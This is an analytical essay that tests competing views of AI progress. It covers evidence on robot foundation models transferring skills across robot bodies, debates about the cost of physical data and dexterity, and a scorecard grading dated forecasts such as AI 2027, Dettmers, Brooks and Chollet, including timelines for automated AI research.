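*Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compares models from several developers on cleaning a dish, putting a sponge in a pot, unzipping a bag and folding shorts. Physical Intelligence's earlier model, π0, succeeded about 72% of the time in the standard setting. Its success rate fell by about 5% when objects were in new positions and by 13% when the objects were unfamiliar. The success rate of ACT, an older method, fell from 48% to 5% with unfamiliar objects. But broad training doesn't guarantee good performance, since two other general-purpose models, OpenVLA and RDT-1B, succeeded only about 13% of the time even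 in the standard setting.

### Unfamiliar bodies

A new robot is a harder test for a model than a new kitchen. If the model can control the new body well with little new data, most of what it has learned must be general, but if each new body requires as much data as the first, it has learned to control particular machines.

In the first large experiment of this kind, *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 sets of recordings from 34 laboratories, with more than a million attempts by 22 kinds of robot. They trained models on the data from nine types of robot arm, then tested one robot on skills that appeared only in another robot's data. The success rate was 27.3% for a model trained without the other robots' data and 75.8% for a model trained with it. When they removed the recordings from the robot that had the skills, the rate fell to 42.8%, so much of the gain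 came from that robot's data.

O'Neill and colleagues also compared two smaller models that learned from the same robot data. The one that had first trained on web images and text succeeded in 48.7% of the trials on borrowed skills, while the one that started from scratch succeeded in none. The robot could thus use another robot's experience only when its model had first learned without a body. However, they did not test the models on a robot that was missing from the training data.

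Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) extended the result to robots whose bodies differ more. One model controlled two kinds of two-armed robot and a humanoid, Apollo, and each robot could do tasks that the developers had recorded only on another robot. Apollo had the least data of its own and gained the most from the other robots' data. But a training method meant to transfer skills between robots helped Apollo less than it helped the two-armed robots, perhaps because Apollo's body is so different from theirs.

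In July 2026 Google DeepMind published results for robots that appeared only in the last stage of the model's training. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) compares two versions of a small model as the hours of new data per task increase.

| New robot | Version of the model | Success with the least new data | Success with the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO101 | First | 0% | 6.7% |
| SO101 | Second | 6.7% | 53.3% |
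| Dexmate | First | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Dexmate | Second | 24.4% | 75.6% |

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that the second version adapts to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. Parada heads robotics at the company, and nobody outside it seems to have helped produce these figures. There may also have been few trials, since every SO101 result is a whole number of fifteenths. The second version's 53.3% could be eight successes in 15, which is compatible with a true rate between about 27% and 79%. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between eight successes and the first version's one.

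The improvement from one version to the next is some of the best evidence for Davidson's reply. Given similar amounts of data on the same new body, the newer model learned far more. These tests are also about as close as anyone has come to Chollet's thought experiment of putting a brain in an octopus, and the model performed fairly well. But the new bodies were all two-armed robots, which are much less strange than an octopus. Google DeepMind lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints as known weaknesses.

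### What a success rate leaves out

A model that has learned to lift a cup may still be unable to lift one with a particular robot's fingers. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, call the distance between the general skill and its use on a particular robot the embodiment gap. Two robots can respond differently to the same command to move a hand five centimetres. Engineers may have to match the model's output to the new robot's controls, adjust how hard it presses on things, and make sure it can stop safely and recover from mistakes. They point out that published success rates do not show the work of closing the gap. Two systems with the same success rate can therefore differ greatly in cost if one needs an afternoon of adjustment and the other needs a team of engineers for three months.

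Domae and colleagues sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by the main work each still required on a new robot. They placed none mainly at the stage of safety and recovery, and they take this to mean that researchers have not yet made safety and recovery a central goal.

Recovery matters because failures add up over a long task. Suppose a robot has to complete ten steps and, like the Dexmate, succeeds at each 75.6% of the time. Without second attempts, it finishes the whole task about 6% of the time. If it notices each failure and can try once more, it finishes 54% of the time. Some robots already do this. In one trial, a water bottle slipped out of Apollo's right hand, and the model switched to using the left hand to pick it up.

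Many failures start before the robot moves. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* also reports tests of a system in which one model plans the steps and another carries them out. When the planner was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, 44.5% of steps failed, and more than half of these failures came from bad plans or instructions. With a planner trained to reason about physical situations, the overall failure rate fell to 22%, and the rate of planning failures fell from 25.5% to 9%. Skill with text evidently does not give a model a full understanding of physical things such as kitchens and suitcases. But more training reduced the planning failures, and the planner did not need a body of its own.

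### Is physical data too dear?

Dettmers expects robots to have little effect on the economy. He argues that physical data is expensive, that specialised machines already run the factories, and that the remaining jobs are not worth automating. Nobody has built a robot that can stitch sleeves onto a T-shirt, for example, but he sees little money in building one. He says he can unload a dishwasher in two minutes and would rather fold his own laundry without creases than leave it to a mediocre robot.

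His claim about cost depends on how quickly extra data reduces failures. Suppose an hour of recorded robot work costs $100, a robot trained on 400 hours fails one time in four, and customers will accept at most one failure in a thousand tries. The failure rate then has to halve eight times.

| Data needed to halve the failure rate | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 100,000 | $10 million |
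| 4 times as much | 26 million | $2.6 billion |
| 10 times as much | 40 billion | $4 trillion |

AI companies could easily afford the first row and could manage the second, but if the third is accurate, Dettmers would be right. He is correct that robot learning shows diminishing returns, but that alone doesn't establish which row applies, and he gives no estimate. Learning from other robots and from the web also lowers the cost, because a company doesn't have to start again for every robot body and building.

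Robots that already do useful work could collect data at little extra cost. The roboticist Ken Goldberg, whom Domae and colleagues cite, therefore sees the cost of data as mainly an early obstacle. He argues that useful data will accumulate only after developers combine learning with conventional engineering well enough to make robots reliable.

Dettmers's claim about demand is weaker. He wants physical tasks in the definition of AGI because they make up the largest part of the economy, but he also says that the unautomated ones have little economic value. Both claims can hardly be true unless machines already do most physical work, and they do not. Factories are also less automated than he suggests. Brooks reports in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that he has visited well over 100 factories in six countries and seen people doing complicated work with their hands in all of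 them.

Dettmers is more convincing when he says that a humanoid won't replace a specialised machine that does one job faster and more precisely. But such machines need a carefully controlled setting. Parada told Rogers (2026), in *Google DeepMind wants Gemini to power many different robots*, that workplaces for conventional robots sometimes have to be laid out to the centimetre or millimetre, because the robots only repeat motions. The unserved market is in places that nobody has arranged for a robot, such as homes, hospitals and building sites.

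### Can robots learn dexterity from video?

Brooks agrees with Dettmers that people expect too much of humanoids, but his reason is different. He thinks that companies are collecting the wrong data. In September 2025 he criticised Tesla and the robotics company Figure for planning to teach humanoids by showing them videos of people at work. He argues as follows:

1. Learning from huge amounts of data has succeeded with speech, images and text.
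2. In each case, engineers first put the data into a form that kept what mattered. Speech systems, for instance, rely on methods from the telephone industry, which had worked out which parts of a sound people need in order to understand it.
3. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.
4. Human dexterity depends on touch.
5. So video of hands lacks information that a robot needs to become dexterous.

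For the fourth step, he describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles, fails to pick up a fallen match, and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

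The match experiment shows that touch makes people faster and more reliable. It doesn't show that a robot needs touch to do the job, because the woman did eventually light the match. However, she had learned to do it with feeling in her fingers, and she could still sense forces in the rest of her hand. Taking four times as long might be acceptable for a robot that works all night.

Robots can already do a lot without touch. Black and colleagues' model made beds and hung up towels using only camera images, joint positions and instructions. This would not surprise Brooks, who quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's explanation that folding a towel needs neither strong wrists nor precision finer than one to three centimetres, and that a camera can see whether the grip is good. Holson has proposed harder tests that any eight-year-old could pass, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside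 out or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

The best evidence against Brooks since then is the claim in Parada's announcement that a humanoid with five-fingered hands can tie knots and seal a plastic bag. She gives no success rates and says that precision and speed must still improve to match humans. The company also trains its models on recordings from robots, so these feats don't show whether human video is enough, which was the plan Brooks attacked.

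His third step describes current practice and may not hold for long. He praises researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove. When a person handles something by moving the robot's fingers, the system records the movements and the sensor readings. If this works on a large scale, humanoids could learn dexterity after all, from richer data than companies have been collecting.

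Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors ask him why he doesn't build humanoids. He now concedes that language models became fluent without the experience of the world that he and most other researchers had thought necessary.

### Robots shipped and work done

Rogers's *Humanoids have bodies. They still need brains* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes hundreds of humanoid robots at an AI conference in Shanghai in July, where they boxed, made lattes and did laundry. Rogers reports that BMW has put humanoids to work in one of its factories and that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree is selling shares worth $900 million, but he writes that these machines still struggle with everyday chores.

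Sales and demonstrations do not show how much useful work the robots do. Sales figures include humanoids that laboratories buy for research rather than for work. A robot folding shirts at a fair may have a hidden human operator, and even an honest demonstration shows a task that the exhibitor chose. Scientific American reports that most humanoids are still learning, either from people who operate them remotely or in simulators.

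The BMW robots are a small piece of evidence against Dettmers, because BMW found jobs to try them on even though car factories are among the most automated workplaces. They do not refute Brooks's prediction that the first *profitable* deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. That would require a company to show that its robots do dexterous work and earn more than they cost.

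Remote operators greatly change that sum. Suppose ten humanoids each work at a quarter of human speed and need help a tenth of the time. Together they do the work of two and a half people and keep one operator busy, which saves one and a half salaries before the cost of the robots. If they need help a quarter of the time, they keep two and a half operators busy and save nothing. Buyers therefore need manufacturers to tell them how many hours of ordinary work each robot does without human help, and how fast it works compared with a person.

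## How have the dated predictions fared?

Brooks's bet against profitable humanoids cannot be settled until the mid-2030s, but other forecasts in this debate have already reached their dates, and several more have early results. The table marks each prediction as right or wrong only if its date has passed or events have already decided it. A prediction is open if there is still time, and too vague if no observation could show that it was false.

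*AI 2027* is a scenario that a group led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at the leading AI company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Ryan Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

| Prediction | What would decide it | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | A machine far better than anyone at every intellectual activity | None by 2000 or since | Wrong |
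| *AI 2027*: $55 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company by the end of 2026 | Reported revenue | Anthropic above $65 billion in July | Right |
| *AI 2027*: 80% success on 11-hour coding tasks by July 2026 | METR's time horizon | 3 hours measured, about 4 extrapolated | Wrong |
| *AI 2027*: AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | Speed-up inside a leading company | Close to that | Open |
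| *AI 2027*: superintelligence by the end of 2027 | As for Good | None | Open |
| Greenblatt: a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | Speed-up inside a leading company | About twofold at Anthropic | Probably wrong |
| Dettmers, 2025: one or two more years of scaling | Gains from larger training runs after 2027 | Scores still rising | Open |
| Dettmers: gains from better racks run out in 2026 or 2027 | Output of whole systems per chip | Still rising in the latest data | Open |
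| Dettmers: AI may have reached a plateau | Scores of the best models | Up 17 ECI points since August 2025 | Wrong |
| Dettmers: firms that spread AI will displace laboratories that pursue superintelligence | No date or measure | Those laboratories are growing fast | Too vague |
| Chollet, 2017: progress stays roughly linear | No unit | Linear on one scale, exponential on another | Too vague |
| Chollet, 2017: AI will not develop AI greater than itself | A better successor built without people | People still direct the work | Open |
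| Brooks, 2018: a new "big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027 | General agreement in the field | Language models, in 2023 | Right on the date only |
| Brooks, 2018: no robot that gives old people physical help with several tasks before 2028 | A product on sale | None | Open |

### Good's missed date

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. He was wrong by at least 25 years. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion refute the mechanism as well as the date.

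An intelligence explosion is supposed to start only once a machine designs machines better than people do, and nobody has built one that can do the whole job. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that people still select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure. Decades without such a machine are little evidence of what would happen once one exists. They count mainly against Good's guess that the machine would be cheap and would come soon.

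The missed date is strong evidence against recursive self-improvement itself only for someone who was also confident about the timing. Suppose someone in 1965 gave the mechanism a 50% chance of being real and, if it was real, a 50% chance of starting by 2000. Once 2000 passed without it, their confidence that it was real should have fallen to 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.5), or 33%. If they had given it only a 10% chance of starting by then, their confidence should have fallen from 50% to 47%.

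El Louadi also points out that yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores on an exam capped at 100% have to rise more slowly near the top. His better evidence is that progress up to November 2025 followed a smooth line, with no bend. That claim could be tested, and METR has since reported such a bend at one company.

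A forecast that comes true does not confirm the mechanism behind it. *AI 2027* was right about revenue, but customers would pay for useful AI whether or not it was improving itself.

### Grading *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published early in the year, compares the group's own AI 2027 scenario with what happened. It grades each quantitative prediction by how fast reality moved relative to the scenario, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. It gives a pace of about 65% for 2025 and finds that most of the qualitative predictions were on time. In July 2026 the authors said the pace was more like 75%.

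The scenario runs for 21 months from publication to the start of 2027, and for 33 months to the end of 2027. At 65% of the pace, those periods stretch to 32 and 51 months, putting the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, the takeoff would fall between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. The authors also expect training compute and research staff to grow more slowly. When they allowed for that in the 65% case, they got a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

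The 65% depends on choices that another grader could reasonably make differently. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern compute, so the authors averaged within each category first to keep compute from dominating, and got between 58 and 66%. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%.

Some of the apparent delay also comes from faulty yardsticks:

- The authors predicted 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI audited the test in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole set, so a flawless programmer could have scored as low as 84%.
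- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published. The published curve contained an error.
- AI's help to researchers got a very low grade, mainly because the authors had overestimated how much it helped at the start. They had not yet seen a METR trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower. One of them explained on the blog Second Thoughts that they had revised the level more than the rate of improvement.

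The financial predictions in *AI 2027* have been fairly accurate. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, against a prediction of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, as the scenario had predicted. By July 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed the scenario's figure for the end of that year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

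*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment written in autumn 2025, was more favorable. It estimated that progress was about one month behind the scenario after six months, which is about 83% of the predicted pace.

The 2026 results are mixed. Naam notes that the scenario implied an 80% horizon of about 11 hours by July. METR had measured three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI's rule for converting ECI points into time horizons suggests about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. By the same rule, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, would reach 11 hours. On that estimate the scenario was only two months early, but nobody has measured Astra's horizon. The scenario's model also implies a horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, which METR's current tasks are too short to check.

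The scenario's prediction about research itself looks better. In it, AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's ratio for Anthropic is also 1.9, which Mowshowitz puts several months ahead of the scenario. The match is partly luck, because the two numbers measure different things. The scenario's figure is the speed of research with AI relative to research without it, while METR's is the pace since October 2025 relative to the pace before. The rough calculation above attributed a factor of 1.6 in METR's ratio to AI. If that is right and AI was already making research 1.2 times as fast before October 2025, the total speedup from AI is 1.6 × 1.2, or about 1.9. If AI gave no speedup before then, the total is 1.6.

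It is also debatable whether the authors ever predicted 2027. Eli Lifland, one of them, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He said a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but they chose detail because it gives people specific hypotheses to test. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s. Their later forecasts may therefore still be right even if the scenario proves wrong about 2027.

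Kokotajlo had earned some trust with an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, from 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that he got most of it right but predicted two events too late. He expected American limits on chip exports in 2024 and AI that beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and both came in late 2022. The blog's author helped to write *AI 2027*, so he has reason to judge Kokotajlo favorably.

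Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this as a testable prediction and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true.

### The record of panels and experts

At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

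| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

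The forecasters predicted benchmark results well but revenue poorly. Many assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. A forecaster who graded her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence also found that she had been a little too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

The forecasters were not typical experts, since most were early in their careers and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmark scores no better than those who expected them later. A year of scores therefore gave little evidence about which long-range expectation is right.

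Forecasts of the research speed-up have mostly been too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, and six weeks later METR estimated about 2 times. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3, so the top of Greenblatt's range could still prove correct. Greenblatt takes the risk of an intelligence explosion seriously, so his low forecast fits poorly with the common complaint that people in AI safety always exaggerate.

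The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, has found a similar error in its own panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concludes from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is an interim judgement about near-term forecasts. An expert can underestimate next year's test scores and still be right that AGI is decades away, if the tests don't measure the abilities that are hardest to achieve.

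In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, estimated when training a transformative AI would become affordable, but one wrong number made her forecast wrong. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a later review of her model. According to the review, she came close on spending and the price of computing, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the true rate was 200%. Over five years, 30% a year makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, and 200% makes them 243 times as efficient. Anyone who forecasts AI from chips alone can likewise underestimate progress in algorithms.

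Sceptics have also had to revise their views quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to work. Two months later he tried some new ones and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Agents may still need years, though, to become reliable at work other than coding.

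### Dettmers after a year

Dettmers wrote in December 2025 that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau, with no meaningful improvements after it. Over the next nine months, the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply, and the top ECI score kept rising at about its usual rate. The plateau claim was wrong about 2026, though Dettmers could reply that he said only that a plateau "might" have come and never predicted one.

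His forecast of one or two more years of scaling remains open until the end of 2027, and spending so far is consistent with it. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* puts the planned increase over 2025 at 77%, in line with the exponentially growing bills he described. He would be wrong if progress continued past 2027 without costs growing at this rate, or if companies kept finding the money to cover them. Anthropic's revenue makes the second outcome more plausible than it seemed when he wrote.

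He also expected frontier laboratories to lose their advantage, and thought the best model might come from companies like Moonshot AI and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had reached the frontier with far less hardware. That hasn't happened yet. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several benchmarks into one index, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) gives 45 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and 44 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The index doesn't measure how cheaply the smaller companies built their models, and a buyer who needs only a good-enough model may prefer theirs.

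Dettmers has been most accurate about adoption. He argued that AI's economic effect is limited by companies' ability to use it rather than by the models' ability. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that report any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The models improved a great deal in that year, so something other than their ability was limiting the effect on profits.

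He gives no date for his larger claim that firms which spread AI through the economy will eventually displace the laboratories that pursue superintelligence. He also assumes that these are different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic pursue very powerful AI and sell to millions of users, so if they prosper, each side could say it was right.

### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to grade them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year. He settled seven more ahead of their dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), leaving 19 open.

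Two of the seven predictions concern robots. He predicted that before 2028 no robot would be able to help old people wash, use the toilet and get in and out of bed, and no delivery robot would be able to carry a parcel from the van to inside the front door. He has seen no solid demonstration of either and considers both predictions safe. They probably are, but under the rule used here they stay open until 2028.

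A "no earlier than" prediction comes true if the event hasn't happened by the given date, whatever the reason. Brooks blames the lack of care robots partly on governments and companies that never paid for the basic research. If he is right, their absence is weaker evidence that physical skills are hard for machines to learn. His predictions were still somewhat risky, since many people in 2018 thought his dates were far too pessimistic.

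In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks admits he was too optimistic in expecting conversational agents with long-term memory to be in use by 2025. Chatbots can search old conversations, but he wants an agent whose understanding keeps developing as the world changes.

He credits himself with predicting that the field would agree on a new big thing "beyond deep learning" between 2023 and 2027. He was right that something new would arrive, but he did not foresee that it would be language models. Language models are a form of deep learning with many more layers, so he was wrong that the new thing would go beyond it.

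Whether Brooks's prediction about driverless taxis has failed depends on what "driverless" means. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless service would carry people between any two points in part of a big American city before 2032. Waymo, Google's sister company, seems to have launched such a service years earlier. Brooks replies that people watch over the cars remotely, and he has added a special grade, "hemming and hawing", for such cases. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 supports his objection. Cars at dark traffic lights requested human confirmation faster than staff could answer, and they blocked junctions. Even so, passengers ride with nobody in the driver's seat. The prediction should have specified a maximum number of human interventions per mile.

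Marcus, too, mostly predicts that things won't happen. By his own count in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct. For 2026 he predicted that home robots would be nearly all demonstration and very little product, which looks right so far. He also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. Whether that holds depends on the definition of AGI, since Noah Smith already claims that it is here.

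### Predictions that cannot fail

Chollet's claim that progress is "roughly linear" has survived since 2017 partly because he never specified a unit. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky objected that the exponential growth of world output refutes it. But Chollet meant discoveries in physics, mathematics and medicine, and Yudkowsky broadly agreed with him about those fields in recent decades. Chollet would have to choose a scale in advance to make the claim testable.

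An earlier version has mathematics but the same weakness. Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, imagined an AI that studies AI and builds each discovery into itself. He assumed that the value of discoveries falls by a constant factor f each time. If K sets their size, the total value is

K/f + K/f² + K/f³ + … = K/(f − 1).

The AI must therefore eventually stagnate. At f = 1.1 the total is 10K, and at f = 1.001 it is 1,000K, but Chollet had no data for estimating f. He also allowed that progress could look exponential at first, if there were enough big discoveries to make. So the model is consistent with both slow progress and many years of explosive progress.

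Chollet's prediction that AI will not develop AI greater than itself is harder to test than it sounds, because he meant that no individual mind can do it, only civilisation as a whole. If thousands of agents built a better successor without human help, a defender could still credit civilisation, since the agents would have relied on human science and on each other. In a later AI Podcast interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet granted that recursive self-improvement is real and denied only that it explodes. Nobody could prove him wrong about that until he said how fast improvement must be to count as an explosion.

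Brooks's new prediction is vaguer than his old ones. He expects the dexterity of robots in use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", but adds that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic. Holson's test of hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out would be a better measure, because it has a clear pass or fail result.

Supporters of the explosion view can protect themselves in the same way. If progress stays steady, they can answer that AI has not yet reached the ability at which it takes off, and this can't be refuted until they specify that ability. *AI 2027* does specify it. In its scenario, superintelligence follows the full automation of coding within about a year. If companies automate coding completely and several years then pass without superintelligence, that part of the forecast will have failed, regardless of when the automation happened.

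## What does each view expect next, and what would tell them apart?

*AI 2027* put the full automation of coding in early 2027. By the start of 2026 its authors expected it years later, but they have since moved their dates most of the way back. They now forecast two milestones in AI research:

- An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
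- A superhuman AI researcher is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

### The explosion view: AI takes over AI research by 2028

Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). By August it had moved to November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029. Eli Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070.

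A calculation in the August update shows how much the forecast dates depend on the assumed growth rate. Kokotajlo guesses that AI makes coding twice as fast today, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If the gain doubles every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, the date is November 2027. If it doubles every ten months, the date is early 2030.

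In November the group went further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. They obtained dates for the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
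|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Run their full model and keep only the runs that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

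The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods draw heavily on data about one company in one unusual year. METR's report was also the main reason for the new forecast. Lifland and colleagues conclude from it that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its old level. They calculate this by adding AI's share of the increase to the old pace of 1. (Dividing the whole pace by what it would be without AI's added help gives the 1.6 calculated earlier.) In August, even Kokotajlo's settings for their model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. But METR would not be surprised if the total pace were 1.3 times the old level instead of 1.9. AI's contribution would then have raised the pace to about 1.24 times its old level, which is within the range that Greenblatt expected for 2026.

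Other people who take the explosion view seriously are more cautious about 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 falls between these dates, though a target is not a forecast. The Indian Express quotes OpenAI as describing a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", which a system could do while still needing human researchers.

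On this view, as Transformer describes it, AI changes AI software research first, then most other digital and physical work, and finally daily life. Existing chips would be enough to start the process, and AI would later speed up the design and production of new ones. Halstead thinks that if hardware research were automated, going from an automated coder to AI better than top experts at all cognitive tasks would probably take no more than five years. Robots would improve late but quickly, once AI could design them and learn from little data.

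Revenue gives an earlier test. The AI Futures Project expects the leading AI company's revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year, down from Anthropic's tenfold growth. Anthropic's revenue had reached $65 billion a year in July 2026, so the forecast implies roughly $325 to $455 billion a year by July 2027.

The leading developer might also pull far ahead. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that acceleration turns a short delay into a large difference in ability. The AI Futures Project puts Chinese developers about seven months behind. At 15 ECI points a year, that gap is about 9 points, and the leader's time horizon would be roughly three times as long. At four times the pace, the same seven months would be 35 points, and the leader's horizon would be 128 times as long.

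### The hardware-limits view: a slowdown from 2027

Dettmers expects larger training runs to stop being worth their cost around 2027. AI would keep helping researchers, but they would have to wait for chips to test their ideas, and new models would bring smaller gains. Chips would improve slowly, and electricity would matter less than the cost of buying more of everything. Smaller developers would catch up with the leaders. Most of the benefit would come from companies learning to use existing models, and robots would have little economic effect.

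Toby Ord expects a milder version, predicting "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and compute. This is compatible with his work on generation times, since progress could slow as compute gets scarcer and speed up later if AI shortens the rounds of self-improvement.

The size of the slowdown that would follow can be estimated from the figures Cunningham and colleagues use. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling, models should gain about 10 points a year from training compute, which grows fivefold annually, and 7 from algorithms, which become three times as efficient each year. The total is slightly above the recent trend of 14 to 16 points a year.

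If growth in training compute fell to 2.5-fold, the current growth rate for sales of computing power, the total would drop to about 13 points. If spending stopped growing and compute grew only through better chips, at 28% a year, the total would drop to about 9 points. Even then, time horizons would grow about 3.5-fold a year, so Dettmers could be right about chips while AI kept improving quickly. His view also requires algorithmic progress to slow because researchers would run short of compute for experiments.

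### The embodied view: slow progress outside software

If the embodied view is right, AI will continue to improve at mathematics, programming and anything else a computer can check, but will struggle with skills that people learn by handling things and with work where the results take years. This view includes no date for a general slowdown. Tom Reed, who expects these weaknesses to hold back AI research itself, told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be poor at inventing new paradigms, meaning fundamentally different ways of building or training AI.

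Brooks expects no profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity before the mid-2030s, and he expects robot hands to remain poor beyond 2036. If he is right, AI would spread quickly through offices but slowly through hospitals, kitchens and building sites, where more chips would make little difference. One developer would also struggle to lead in every field, because each field would need its own source of experience, and hospitals and factories own much of that experience.

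### Outcomes in between

Software could improve explosively and then level off when it reached a hardware limit. Each doubling would take less time than the last for a year or two, then more, until the supply of chips set the pace. Burtsev finds that self-amplifying progress can end this way within one approach to AI, as good ideas become harder to find, and that a new architecture could start it again. The AI Futures Project made its model less explosive in August by adding the time needed to train each new system.

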